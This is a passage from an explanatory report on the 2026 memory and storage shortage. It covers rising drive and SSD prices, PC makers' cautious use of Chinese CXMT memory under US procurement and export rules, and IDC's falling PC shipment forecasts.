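Prices could still rise from one quarter to the next, even though Romano had said that purchase orders had already settled volumes and prices for all of 2026. Some of Western Digital's agreements include scheduled increases, and others expired during the year, so customers had to negotiate new ones in a tighter market. Mosley said that Seagate's recent price increases came mostly from renewals. Drives sold outside the contracts also became more expensive, as did consumer and PC drives.

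The memory shortage also raised the cost of making hard drives, which contain a little DRAM and NAND flash. Sennesael said that both had become more expensive. Western Digital normally expects its cost per terabyte to fall by about 10% a year, but by the third quarter the fall had slowed to 4–5%. At Seagate it had slowed from about 15% to the middle single digits. Romano said that Seagate was passing the higher costs on to customers, with a delay where a contract fixed the price. The margins show that prices rose far more than costs.

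### Dearer drives in the shops

Shoppers paid more well before the cloud companies did. In early 2026, heise found that hard drives in German shops cost about 20–50% more than in mid-2025. The drive makers' average revenue per terabyte had hardly changed by then, because it mostly reflects what data centres pay under contract. People buying a single drive had no contract to protect them from price rises. Shops and distributors may also have raised their own margins, which would not appear in either company's results.

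SSD prices rose too. Heise reported that many models of up to two terabytes, including Samsung's, cost about 50% more than in summer 2025. SSDs from Kingston, Lexar and Patriot cost two to three times as much as they had that summer. These brands buy their flash from other companies, while Samsung makes its own.

heise linked these increases to the hard drive shortage. As data centres turned to high-capacity SSDs instead, manufacturers moved production towards those models and away from the ones in shops. That was only one cause of the flash shortage.

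SSDs with the Western Digital name were disappearing from shelves because the company had separated from SanDisk in 2025, not because of AI. SanDisk was continuing the same products under its own brand.

As the price gap widened, data centres had less reason to replace hard drives with SSDs. By October, 中新经纬 was reporting that the flash shortage was instead increasing demand for hard drives. The gap also gives drive makers room to charge more, because their customers' only alternative is much more expensive. In the spring, a Barclays analyst asked Tan how much more customers would pay. Tan replied that Western Digital aimed to keep its prices predictable so that customers could plan their data centres around hard drives.

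There is less evidence on shop prices in late 2026. 快科技 wrote in October that hard drive prices had risen several times over, but gave no figures. The drive makers' average prices rose far less, though some models in Chinese shops may have risen by much more than that average. Western Digital's consumer revenue was 19% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. If its consumer prices rose by the company-wide average of 28%, it sold about 7% less capacity to consumers.

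Seagate's shipments to customers outside data centres also fell, from about 25 exabytes in the last quarter of 2025 to about 22 in the third quarter of 2026. Part of the fall is seasonal, because consumers buy more drives at the end of the year. Over the same period, Seagate's shipments to data centres grew from 165 exabytes to about 198.

Heise's SSD figures are almost certainly out of date. According to TrendForce's forecasts, NAND contract prices more than doubled between the first and fourth quarters of 2026. This increase matters more to PC makers than hard drive prices do, since most new laptops have only an SSD.

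## Whether PC makers could turn to Chinese memory

PC makers that could not get enough memory from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron could try China's CXMT, the only other large DRAM supplier. By August 2026, HP, ASUS and Acer were reportedly using its chips, but only in small amounts and only in laptops for sale outside the United States. The chips cost as much as Samsung's. US law did not stop companies from selling PCs with Chinese memory to ordinary customers, but US government agencies will have to stop buying such PCs at the end of 2027.

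### What Nikkei reported in February

Nikkei Asia reported on 5 February 2026 that HP, Dell, Acer and ASUS were considering Chinese memory chips for the first time. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (*HP, Dell, Acer and Asus mull using Chinese memory chips*, 2026).

The two American companies were testing the chips themselves. HP had begun qualifying CXMT's DRAM and planned to watch the market until mid-year, according to Taiwan News. If DRAM was still scarce then, HP might buy from CXMT for PCs sold outside the United States. DRAM stayed scarce, and prices kept rising.

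Dell was testing CXMT's DRAM in case prices kept rising. Nikkei's sources said Dell saw CXMT as a potential "lifesaver" for the consumer electronics market, though the tests did not commit Dell to buying anything.

The Taiwanese brands Acer and ASUS relied more on their Chinese contract manufacturers to find memory. These manufacturers assemble and often design laptops for several brands. A PC brand normally buys the processor, memory and screen itself and leaves the minor parts to the contract manufacturer. During the shortage, brands began asking contract manufacturers to find memory through their own contacts. ASUS had asked its Chinese partners to look for chips for some notebook projects so that production could continue if supplies ran short.

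Acer had committed itself less than ASUS. Taiwan News describes Acer only as open to Chinese chips if its suppliers could get them, although the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Leading PC manufacturers considering using Chinese memory chips, report claims* puts the two companies in the same position. Acer's chairman, Jason Chen, said that new capacity at Chinese suppliers could ease the worldwide shortage.

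A contract manufacturer that also builds devices for Chinese brands may already buy memory from CXMT, so a PC brand may be able to get chips quickly through it. But customers will blame the brand if a laptop crashes, so the brand still has to make sure the memory works in its own design.

### How a PC maker qualifies new memory

Qualifying a new DRAM supplier takes months, according to TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus*, and includes tests of the electrical signals, the heat and the whole machine. The details differ between companies, but the work usually goes roughly like this:

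1. The chipmaker sends samples and specifications. Engineers at the PC maker check the speed, voltage and capacity against the laptop's design.
2. They measure whether data travels between the memory and the processor without errors, which engineers call signal integrity. With DDR5-5600, a common type of laptop memory, each data line carries 5.6 billion bits a second, so a small electrical difference between two makers' chips can matter.
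3. They run the laptop at full load until it is hot. DRAM loses its charge faster at high temperatures, so the chip has to refresh more often.
4. They test complete laptops with each processor and each version of the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine. They restart the laptops many times, put them to sleep and wake them, and run memory tests for days. If the new chips need different timings, the firmware has to change.
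5. The company builds a trial batch. If few machines fail, it approves the chips for that model.

Memory modules are standard parts, so a PC maker can reuse much of this work for other laptops with the same processor. Soldered memory takes more work because the chips are part of the main board, so the maker has to test them with each board design. Faulty soldered memory is also more expensive to fix, since a repair shop may have to replace the whole board, while a bad module can be replaced in minutes.

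An executive at a gaming PC company told Nikkei that qualification takes two quarters. HP's experience fits that estimate. HP had begun qualifying CXMT's memory by early February, and The Asia Business Daily's *Memory Chip Shortage... "Global PC Makers Begin Adopting China's CXMT Products"* reports that HP, ASUS and Acer finished around the middle of the year. The process seems to have taken HP about five months or more, even though it had sped up its testing of new parts.

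Chinese chips therefore arrived too late for the worst price rises. According to TrendForce, conventional DRAM contract prices more than tripled over the first two quarters of 2026, while PC makers were still testing the Chinese chips. A company that wanted an alternative supplier by January would have had to start work in mid-2025, when memory was still cheap and it had little reason to pay for the tests.

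Approving CXMT's memory for a laptop is still useful, because the PC maker can then buy more of it at short notice, as long as CXMT has chips to sell.

### How much CXMT could supply

CXMT had about 5% of the DRAM market in February, according to Counterpoint figures cited by Taiwan News. Its share had roughly doubled by the middle of the year, and its third-quarter DRAM revenue was about $17 billion.

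These revenue shares are an uncertain guide to how many chips CXMT made. The research firm Yole Group put CXMT's share of wafer output above 10% when it had only about 5% of revenue. An average CXMT wafer therefore brought in at most about half as much revenue as an average wafer elsewhere. One likely reason is that CXMT uses older manufacturing processes, which fit fewer bits on each wafer. It also sold hardly any HBM, which at that time cost far more per gigabyte than ordinary memory.

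Prices of ordinary DRAM caught up with HBM prices during 2026, so a company that sold mostly ordinary DRAM, such as CXMT, gained revenue share even if it shipped no more chips. CXMT was also expanding, but its output probably grew by less than the jump in its revenue share from 5% to 10% suggests.

Foreign PC brands also had to compete with Chinese customers for these chips. CXMT supplies the phone makers Huawei, Xiaomi and Oppo, as well as the cloud businesses of ByteDance and Alibaba. The gaming PC executive expected most of CXMT's new capacity to go to Chinese companies such as Huawei and Lenovo, which would leave little for other brands.

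As a hypothetical example, if CXMT made 10 of every 100 gigabytes of the world's DRAM and sold a fifth of its output to PC brands outside China, those brands would get 2 of every 100 gigabytes. IDC forecast that world DRAM output would grow by 16% in 2026, so improvements at existing factories would add several times more memory than CXMT would sell to these brands.

CXMT raised money for expansion by listing its shares in Shanghai, where their price rose 466%. It planned to spend most of its investment on wafer lines and better DRAM processes rather than on HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Three major PC makers now using Chinese memory*. That should help PC makers more than expanding HBM production would. However, TechRadar reports that CXMT was giving priority to Huawei's AI plans. Both reports can be true, because AI servers also need a lot of ordinary DRAM.

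### The technical gap

CXMT is furthest behind in HBM. In October 2026 it sent samples of HBM3E, the generation used in Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, to the Chinese AI chip designers T-Head and Cambricon. EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production as U.S. Rules Limit HBM Shipments* (2026) gives its yield, the share of products that work, as 20–30%. SK hynix's yield is about 70%, so CXMT would have to start about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many parts to deliver the same number of working ones.

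PC makers don't use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but CXMT's production of it could still hurt them. American export rules limit the HBM that foreign companies can ship to China, so Chinese AI companies need a supplier at home. If CXMT makes more HBM while most of it fails, it will use up many wafers that could have become laptop memory.

The HBM yields are weak evidence about CXMT's ordinary DRAM, which needs no stacking. Qualification by PC makers is better evidence, and if Nikkei's sources were right, several large ones found the chips good enough for laptops sold under their own names. That doesn't show whether CXMT can match its rivals' fastest or most power-efficient memory, and *HP, Asus and Acer reportedly turn to CXMT for laptop memory* (Wang, 2026) describes the laptops as selected budget models.

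### YMTC's flash

YMTC has a stronger position in its own market, ranking third by the amount of flash it ships. It also sells SSDs outside China, including in Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and Thailand.

MS Hwang, a research director at Counterpoint, told Nikkei that China's NAND makers had grown large enough to fund further expansion from their earnings and that the country's DRAM makers would probably do the same.

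YMTC nevertheless played a smaller part in the PC makers' reported plans. HP and Dell were testing CXMT's DRAM, and the laptops Nikkei described in August contained CXMT's chips. DRAM was the more urgent problem because its price had risen more than that of flash, and PC makers had built up large stocks of flash by the third quarter. YMTC also faced American export controls that did not apply to CXMT.

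### What US rules forbid

The table shows the main rules that affect a PC maker's use of CXMT's or YMTC's chips.

| Rule | Chinese makers covered | What a PC maker may not do | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies (section 1260H) | CXMT and YMTC | Nothing, by itself | – |
| Pentagon purchasing ban (section 805) | Every company on that list | Sell the Pentagon goods that include the listed companies' products, with some exceptions | 30 June 2027 |
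| Federal purchasing ban (section 5949) | CXMT and YMTC | Sell federal agencies electronic products that contain their chips, with some exceptions | 23 December 2027 |
| Commerce Department's Entity List | YMTC | Send YMTC American goods or technology covered by the controls without a licence | December 2022 |

None of these rules makes it illegal to sell a laptop with Chinese memory to a household or a private company, even in the United States. The title of a letter to the commerce secretary from the House committee on competition with China, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick Hold Firm on Chinese Memory Chips Ban*, could lead readers to think there is a general ban.

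### The Pentagon's list and the version it withdrew

Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021 requires the Pentagon to publish, at least once a year until the end of 2030, a list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. Listing doesn't automatically bring sanctions, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *FAR proposed rule would prohibit certain semiconductor products and services* (2026), but other laws use the list to determine whose products the government may buy. A 1999 law went further by letting the president use emergency economic powers against companies on an earlier list.

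The Pentagon added CXMT to its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. On 13 February 2026, a week after Nikkei's report, it posted a new version that left out CXMT and YMTC and added Alibaba and Baidu. The Standard's *US withdraws newly updated list of firms allegedly aiding China's military* reports that within about an hour the Pentagon asked the Federal Register, the government's official journal, to take the list down and gave no reason. Caixin Global's *Pentagon Retracts Chinese Military Companies List Twice in Two Days* (2026) reports that the list reappeared the next day and the Pentagon withdrew it again.

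The withdrawn version of the list, which omitted CXMT, never took effect, so the January 2025 list remained in force with CXMT still on it. News of the removal could easily have misled a PC maker testing CXMT's chips that week.

The Pentagon published a final version of the list in June that was almost identical to February's, except that CXMT and YMTC were back on it, according to The Jerusalem Post and DLA Piper (2026). The Jerusalem Post notes that President Trump had a trip to China pending in February. That may have affected the timing, but it does not explain why the Pentagon removed the two memory makers and then restored them.

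The Department of Defense's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives short reasons for including each company on the June list. It cites CXMT's affiliation with China's industry ministry and with the agency that supervises state-owned companies. For YMTC, it cites indirect state ownership and indirect links to the industry ministry and to the agency for defence science and industry. It says many other companies, including Alibaba, also contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces. It does not say this about CXMT or YMTC, although the House committee's letter refers to CXMT's role in that policy.

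CXMT sued the Pentagon in a Washington federal court on 28 August to get off the list. In *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), a South China Morning Post story that ChinaTechNews republished, the Shanghai lawyer Mark Shi says the case will test whether broad ties to a ministry or a state-asset regulator are enough to label a company as linked to the military. He thinks recent rulings on other Chinese companies show that judges are willing to examine the government's evidence. YMTC filed a similar lawsuit in December 2025.

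The list matters to PC makers because of section 805 of the defence act for 2024. Since 30 June 2026, the law has barred the Pentagon from signing purchasing contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027, it also bars contracts for goods that include a listed company's products. On a plain reading, that could cover a laptop with CXMT memory. But the law has exceptions, and in February the Pentagon was still drafting the detailed rule, so PC makers did not yet know how it would treat one chip inside a finished computer.

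Another law bars the Pentagon from buying chips from companies that knowingly supply chips to Huawei. CXMT sells to Huawei, so winning its lawsuit would not automatically make it an acceptable supplier to the Pentagon.

### The federal purchasing ban from December 2027

The broader restriction is section 5949 of the defence act for 2023. It applies to all executive agencies and names CXMT and YMTC directly, so it would still cover both companies if the Pentagon removed them from its list.

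A US law bans government agencies from buying electronic products that include the two companies' chips, starting on 23 December 2027. The FAR Council, the group of agencies that writes the US government's purchasing rules, published a draft rule on how to apply the ban, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026), on 17 February 2026, twelve days after Nikkei's report. The council took comments until 20 April, and the rule was still pending in August, according to *semiconductors*, a page of columns on chip policy from the Japanese company TIMEWELL.

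Under the draft, a company that wants to sell laptops to an agency would first have to make a "reasonable inquiry" into the chips inside them. It could start with suppliers' websites and other public information. If that wasn't enough, it would have to ask its suppliers. It would then certify that the laptops contain no banned chips. If it later found one, it would have 72 hours to report it.

The ban would cover ordinary laptops from a shop, even when an agency buys only one. US purchasing rules often exempt very small purchases, but the council said that exempting them here would leave a security risk. This makes it harder for a PC maker to solve the problem by keeping Chinese chips out of just its government models, because an agency employee might buy a consumer laptop from a retailer. The retailer would then need to know whose memory was in it.

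Agencies can keep PCs they bought before the deadline and get spare parts for them. Commercial products with no available alternative are exempt for one more year, until 23 December 2028. An agency head can also approve a waiver for up to two years at a time if no acceptable product is available when needed at a reasonable price and the waiver would not harm critical national security interests. A severe memory shortage might help an agency make that case. A PC maker would find it harder to argue that no alternative exists while other laptops with Samsung, SK hynix or Micron memory are on sale.

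The council estimated that the rule would cost about $1.9 billion over ten years, nearly all of it paid by businesses. More than a quarter of the total would fall in the first year, when companies would have to find out where their chips come from.

For a PC maker, this tracing could be a bigger burden than the ban itself. Brands often fit the same laptop model with memory from several suppliers, depending on what is available. If CXMT is one of them, an American agency could be allowed to buy one laptop but not another with the same name and specification. The maker would have to record which machines contain which chips or keep CXMT's memory out of every model that might reach an agency. The simplest solution is to use CXMT's chips only in models for other countries, as HP's February plan did.

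SSDs are harder to check because a PC maker may buy a complete drive from a company that didn't make the flash chips in it. The PC maker then has to ask the drive's supplier whether YMTC made them.

### Export controls and the threat of more rules

The Commerce Department put YMTC on its Entity List in December 2022. The listing restricts what companies can send to YMTC, such as American manufacturing equipment, software and technical information, but does not forbid companies to buy its flash. It can still complicate qualification, because engineers at the PC maker and the chipmaker usually exchange technical data to solve problems. A PC maker would have to check whether it needed a licence before sending YMTC anything covered by the controls.

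The House committee's letter asked the Commerce Department to speed up a formal review and add CXMT to the Entity List. It also asked for tighter restrictions on YMTC. In November, Seyfferth (2026) reported in *Senator Cotton fordert US-Verbot für Chinas Speicherhersteller CXMT* that Senator Tom Cotton wanted to shut CXMT out of the US market altogether.

Adding CXMT to the Entity List would mainly make it harder for the company to buy American equipment and expand its factories, but PC makers could still buy its chips. A market ban like the one Cotton wants could stop them from selling laptops with those chips in the United States.

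Apple's experience shows that political pressure can matter even without a legal ban. Tom's Hardware wrote in August that Apple was reportedly lobbying the US government for permission to buy CXMT's chips, although none of the rules above requires permission for such a purchase. The same month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration opposed Apple buying Chinese memory, according to TIMEWELL. Other American PC makers had good reason to expect the same opposition.

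Tom's Hardware had raised two further risks in February. The United States and China had agreed to a tariff truce of only one year, and former Samsung employees were alleged to have passed stolen DRAM technology to CXMT. Neither stopped PC makers from buying CXMT's memory, but both made it riskier to design a laptop around it.

### Small amounts from mid-2026

In early August, Nikkei reported that many large PC makers had finished qualifying CXMT's DRAM and that HP, ASUS and Acer had started using it. They used very limited quantities in very few laptop models, none of them for the American market.

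The accounts of Nikkei's report don't include the number of laptops. TechRadar mentions "a few thousand budget laptops in Europe and Asia", but it cites no source for the figure and seems to be illustrating how small the volumes were.

The companies did not confirm the report. Acer told Nikkei that it worked with many suppliers and that it did not name them. Tom's Hardware noted that this was not a denial. But Acer had given Nikkei almost the same answer in February, before it was known to be using any Chinese memory, so the statement is not evidence either way.

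PC makers had two reasons for caution. One, American rules and politics, explains why the laptops with Chinese memory were meant for other countries. It doesn't explain why there were so few of them, since HP, ASUS and Acer all sell many laptops in Europe and Asia, where those rules hardly apply.

Fear of the existing suppliers explains that better. A PC company executive told Nikkei, "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment," and said the big three held more than 90% of the market. Their share had fallen to about 87% by the third quarter, but PC makers still depended on them for almost all their DRAM. A PC maker that gained a little memory from CXMT but lost a larger allocation from Samsung would be worse off.

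Suppose a PC maker gets 95 units of memory from the big three and 5 from CXMT. If it doubles its purchases from CXMT and the big three respond by cutting its allocation by a tenth, it gains 5 units from CXMT but loses 9.5 from the others. Nikkei's sources described a worry about this kind of reaction, but the accounts of its report mention no case of a chipmaker punishing a customer.

Buyers also could not reserve CXMT's DRAM beyond the current quarter, according to TechRadar. A laptop usually stays on sale for about a year, so a maker could not rely on CXMT as the only supplier for a model. The chips were more useful as a supplement when other memory fell short. A supply chain manager who works with HP and ASUS told Nikkei that the companies did not want to neglect a potentially important source while the market was so tight.

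### Dell's position

What Dell did is less clear. It was testing CXMT's DRAM in February. In June, a headline in *Chinese memory brands ditch Samsung and Micron for homegrown CXMT and YMTC* (Liu, 2026) listed Dell, HP and the memory brand Corsair among the companies already adopting Chinese DDR5. But the accounts of Nikkei's August report name only HP, ASUS and Acer.

"Adopting" could refer to Dell's tests rather than to chips in finished laptops, which would fit all three reports. Dell may also have finished qualifying the chips without ordering any, a possibility Nikkei's sources raised in February. The evidence supports saying that Dell tested the chips, but not that it sold PCs with them.

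### Were the Chinese chips cheaper?

CXMT's DRAM is "definitely no cheaper than the likes of Samsung," according to one of Nikkei's sources, although new suppliers often offer lower prices to win customers.

This comparison comes from one unnamed person, and prices can differ between customers and types of chip. But it makes sense in a shortage, because CXMT could sell everything it made to Chinese phone makers, cloud companies and PC brands and had no need to offer foreign customers a discount. Its chips may even have cost some buyers more than their usual supply, since a PC maker whose long-term agreement sets a maximum price could be paying its other suppliers less than the current market price.

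Even a large discount would have made little difference to PC prices at these volumes. In the earlier example, the memory and SSD in the $1,000 laptop cost $315 after their prices tripled. If DRAM accounted for $200 of this and CXMT charged 20% less, the laptop would cost $40 less to make. If the PC maker used CXMT's memory in only one in 20 laptops, it would save an average of $2 per laptop.

CXMT's chips helped with supply, although buyers had to pay as much as before. A PC maker that has a processor, a screen and a customer but no memory loses the whole sale. If it can buy DRAM from CXMT, even at Samsung's price, it can build the laptop and earn its usual profit.

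People who build their own PCs were also gaining CXMT as a source, since motherboard makers such as Gigabyte had announced support for its memory. Liu reported that some Chinese module makers were turning away from the big three, which could put more CXMT chips into the modules that shops sell. Those module makers also buy at market prices, so shoppers had no more reason than PC makers to expect low prices.

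CXMT could also ease the shortage for companies that don't buy from it. If Lenovo uses more CXMT DRAM in China, it may need less from Samsung, which could then sell more to other customers. Those customers might be cloud companies rather than PC makers such as HP or Acer.

Acer's forecasts show that PC makers expected little short-term relief from additional supply. In February, Chen spoke hopefully of new Chinese capacity. But in September, Acer still expected PC prices to rise further, even though memory supply was improving.

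Hwang thought China's memory makers could have an outsized effect in a future downturn. When chips are scarce, CXMT can charge the same as Samsung. If demand falls after CXMT has built more factories, it will have to compete for customers, and the PC makers that qualified its chips in 2026 will be able to buy from it without another two quarters of tests.

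## What happened to PC sales, and when relief is expected

By IDC's count, makers shipped about 7% fewer PCs in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, and almost all of the fall came in the third quarter. Their revenue still rose, because average prices rose faster than shipments fell. IDC expects another large fall in shipments in 2027. It expects PC prices to start falling only in the second half of 2028, and by just a few per cent.

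### How early buying emptied the third quarter

Research firms measure shipments, which are the PCs that makers send to shops, distributors and large customers. A laptop in a distributor's warehouse counts as shipped even if nobody buys it for months. Shipments rise when shops stock up and fall when they sell off that stock, even if the public keeps buying PCs at the same rate.

PC makers began building up stock in late 2025 in case parts ran short. PC shipments grew 9.6% in the last quarter of that year, according to IDC's *2025 Holiday PC Shipments Exceed Expectations as Vendors Accelerate Inventory Purchases* (Ubrani and Bouchard, 2026). Many people were also replacing computers because Microsoft had stopped supporting Windows 10.

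In early 2026, households and companies also bought PCs early to avoid the coming price rises, which kept shipments growing in the first quarter. IDC later called that growth "largely borrowed from the future", as quoted in PC Gamer's *New data predicts PC sales will tank in 2026*. Shipments fell in the second quarter after nine quarters of growth, according to Telecompaper's *PC shipments fall in Q2 after two-year growth*. The fall was small because makers and shops were still adding to their stock.

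By the third quarter, shops had plenty of PCs, but fewer people wanted one at the new prices. Shipments fell to 62.7 million, 20.1% below a year earlier, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). They were 9.1% lower than in the second quarter, although the third is normally bigger. Slashdot's *Q3 2026 Was Historically Bad For PC Shipments* (2026), quoting PCMag, calls it the worst third-quarter fall IDC has recorded.

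IDC revises its figures as more data arrives, so the table gives both the first and later figures where they differ. The first figures come from IDC's *PC Shipments Accelerate in Q3 Signaling Steady Refresh of Existing Installed Base* (2025), *PC Market Enters Volatile Year with Confidence* (Bouchard and Ngatia, 2026), Ubrani and Bouchard (2026), and the two IDC releases already named.

| Quarter | Shipments, millions | Change on a year earlier |
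|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 75.8, later 78.5 | +9.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 76.4 | +9.6% |
| Q1 2026 | 65.6 | +2.5%, later +3% |
| Q2 2026 | 68.2, later about 69.0 | −4.9%, later −3.8% |
| Q3 2026 | 62.7 | −20.1% |

Changes in shops' stock can distort these figures considerably. Suppose customers buy 100 PCs every quarter. Shops order 106 in each of the first two quarters, so they have 12 left over and need to order only 88 in the third. Shipments fall by 17% between the second and third quarters, even though customers buy the same number of PCs.

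Actual demand weakened in 2026. IDC blamed high prices, a worsening economy, continuing parts shortages and the earlier stocking up, but did not estimate how much each contributed. The 7% fall over nine months is a better guide to demand than the third quarter alone, because some of the stocking up and selling off cancels out over the longer period.

IDC calculated the 20.1% fall in PC shipments from a base of 78.5 million in the third quarter of 2025 (Silva, *IDC report shows worldwide PC shipments dropped 20.1% in Q3 2026*). IDC had first reported 75.8 million for that quarter, and measured against that figure, the fall would have been about 17%.

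### How IDC's forecast for 2026 changed

IDC first forecast a mild decline. Within weeks it said this was no longer realistic, but it did not formally cut the forecast until February 2026. The table shows each version.

| Published | PC shipments in 2026 | Later years |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | −2.4% | – |
| December 2025, moderate scenario | −5% | – |
| December 2025, pessimistic scenario | −9% | – |
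| February and March 2026 | −11.3% | 2027 flat, recovery in 2028 |
| June 2026 | −11.3% | No real relief before the end of 2027 |
| December 2026 | −13.9%, to 255 million | 2027: −11.2%, to 227 million; 2028: +4.0% |

The December 2025 figures were scenarios, and IDC did not change its official forecast, according to Tech Newsday's *IDC warns global PC shipments could further drop in 2026*. IDC published them because the memory shortage had become much worse since mid-October. Even in the pessimistic scenario, average PC prices rose by only 6–8%.

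IDC (2026) went below that scenario on 26 February, when it cut its forecast to −11.3%. Ubrani and Reith (2026) repeated the figure two weeks later in the press release *IDC Cuts 2026 PC Outlook to -11.3%*. They expected shortages of memory and other parts to limit how many PCs makers could build, and rising component prices to add to the problem. IDC compiled the forecast before the conflict in the Middle East escalated, according to Tom's Hardware's *IDC slashes 2026 PC shipment forecast amid memory shortages*, so it did not account for the escalation.

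In June IDC kept its forecast for the year unchanged and predicted a 20% fall in the fourth quarter, according to MacRumors' *MacBook Neo Disrupts a PC Market in Decline, IDC Says* (2026). IDC (2026) had raised its forecast for notebooks because Apple's new low-cost laptop, the MacBook Neo, was selling better than expected. Since the total did not change, IDC presumably lowered its forecast for other PCs.

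TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) describes the December forecast, in which IDC blamed the memory shortage for falls in PC shipments in both 2026 and 2027. Data-centre companies were still buying up memory, and PC makers were raising prices and concentrating on expensive models in response.

The cut from −11.3% to −13.9% is less dramatic than it looks, because it seems to come mainly from IDC raising its count for 2025. The quarterly figures for 2025 that IDC had published by July 2026 add up to roughly 288 million PCs, if the first quarter is calculated from the growth rate reported a year later. A fall of 11.3% from that total leaves about 255 million, the same number as in the December forecast. The December figures put the 2025 total at about 296 million.

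The outlook for 2027 changed much more. In February IDC expected shipments to level off in 2027, but in December it expected them to fall by another 28 million to 227 million, which would be the lowest total since 2005.

The fourth quarter of 2026 also looks worse than it did in June. Subtracting the first three quarters from 255 million leaves about 58 million PCs, about a quarter fewer than IDC first reported for the fourth quarter of 2025. IDC had forecast a 20% fall.

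### What other research firms found

Omdia, another research firm that counts PC shipments, recorded a similar drop of 21.2% in the third quarter, according to 新浪科技's *IDC&Omdia：2026年Q3全球PC出货量同比下降20.1%至21.2%* (2026). Omdia had also reported falling shipments in the second quarter, according to Lilly's *Memory Prices Are Tanking PC Shipments, But There's A Surprise Silver Lining* (2026).

The timing was different in the United States. Omdia's *US PC Shipments Grew 1.0% in 2Q26* (2026) reports that American shipments fell by 7.0% in the first quarter, then grew by 1.0% in the second, to 18.8 million. Omdia still forecast a 10.7% fall for the year, so it must have expected a much steeper drop in the second half.

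Counterpoint was more optimistic in percentage terms. In March it forecast that shipments would fall only 5% in 2026, to 262 million PCs, according to Apple World Today's *Apple ‘uniquely positioned’ to turn PC market volatility into a growth opportunity* (2026). But that total is just 3% higher than IDC's December forecast. The two firms disagree more about 2025 shipments, since Counterpoint's forecast started from about 276 million PCs, some 20 million fewer than IDC's later count.

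TrendForce, which forecasts notebooks separately, said in September that it expected notebook shipments to fall by 9.4% in 2026. This was a slightly smaller drop than in its previous forecast, because processors had become easier to get.

### Why revenue rose while shipments fell

In the first three quarters of 2026, PC shipments fell by 7% and the average price rose by about 20%, according to 凤凰网's *等等党死心了！内存危机引爆PC大涨价* (2026), a Chinese report on IDC's December forecast. Revenue therefore grew by almost 12% (1.20 × 0.93 = 1.116).

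The table does the same for IDC's annual forecasts. Figures marked "about" are calculations from IDC's numbers. The average price for 2026 combines the 20% rise up to September with the 34.8% rise IDC expects for the fourth quarter.

| Period | Shipments | Average price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2026 | −7% | about +20% | about +12% |
| 2026, March forecast | −11.3% | about +15% | +1.6% |
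| 2026, December forecast | −13.9% | about +23% | about +6% |
| 2027, December forecast | −11.2% | +15.7% | about +3% |

In March, IDC expected the PC market to be worth $274 billion in 2026. Its forecast for the number of PCs held up fairly well, but prices rose much more than it expected. If the December forecast is right, buyers will spend about 9% more on PCs in 2027 than in 2025 and get almost a quarter fewer machines.

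Revenue growth slows sharply at the end of 2026. With an average price 34.8% higher and about a quarter fewer PCs, fourth-quarter revenue would be roughly the same as a year earlier, or slightly lower if IDC has also raised its count for late 2025.

TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026) reported in September that makers were earning more by selling more expensive AI PCs. But HP's operating profit from PCs fell by about 41% in the quarter to October, even though its PC revenue grew.

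### Who lost most

People looking for a cheap PC had the fewest options. TechSpot reports that IDC said PC and phone makers were "decapitating" the low end of their markets to protect their margins.

Average prices for Windows laptops in North America rose especially fast, by 60.5% year on year in the fourth quarter, according to Brecher in *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops*. The figure must be partly a forecast, because the article appeared on 3 December, four weeks before the quarter ended, although it presents the increase as having already happened. Part of the increase comes from makers selling fewer cheap models.

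The Windows figure excludes the MacBook Neo, a new low-cost option. IDC thought the Neo would keep some other cheap notebooks on sale, because Windows PC makers would have to compete with it through promotions and new processors. Apple World Today reports that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo doubled his forecast for Neo shipments in 2026 to 10 million. That would be about 4% of the PCs IDC expects makers to ship, so the Neo can replace only part of the cheap range that other brands have dropped.

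Apple was also the only one of the five largest makers to grow clearly in the second quarter. The table gives IDC's first figures for that quarter, before it revised the total.

| Maker | Q2 2025, millions | Q2 2026, millions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | 17.0 | 16.6 | −2.1% |
| HP | 14.3 | 13.0 | −9.0% |
| Dell | 9.8 | 9.3 | −5.0% |
| Apple | 6.1 | 6.7 | +10.1% |
| ASUS | 5.0 | 5.0 | +0.2% |
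| All others | 19.6 | 17.5 | −10.5% |
| Total | 71.7 | 68.2 | −4.9% |

PC shipments fell by 3.5 million, and makers outside the top five accounted for 2.1 million of that drop. This fits IDC's expectation that large brands would take market share from smaller ones during the shortage. But the group outside the top five includes Acer, a big company, so the figure does not measure small makers' losses alone. HP is also large, yet its shipments fell almost as fast as those of the smaller brands. MacRumors reports that Apple had too little memory for its Mac mini and Mac Studio desktops.

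The big brands did worse in the third quarter, when Lenovo, HP and Dell each shipped over 20% fewer PCs than a year earlier, according to PCMag's report on Slashdot. Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite* puts their combined decline at 11.6 million PCs. If that figure comes from the same IDC data, the three companies account for nearly three-quarters of the market's decline, although they had only 57% of the market in the second quarter.

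One likely reason is that large makers had the money and the parts to ship more PCs to shops early in the year. A small brand that couldn't get memory in the spring had less unsold stock in the autumn. Any single quarter's figures, including the second quarter's, are therefore a poor test of whether big companies gained from the shortage.

### When companies expect relief

The forecasts differ by more than three years, partly because the people making them are predicting different things.

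Acer's forecast is the earliest. Silva reports in *Acer chairman thinks PC prices may peak by mid‑2027* that the chairman, Jason Chen, said in September 2026 that average PC prices might peak around the middle of 2027 and ease in the second half of that year. Acer sells PCs, so it has mixed interests in making this forecast. Warning that prices will rise for another nine months encourages people to buy now, but predicting lower prices afterwards gives others a reason to wait.

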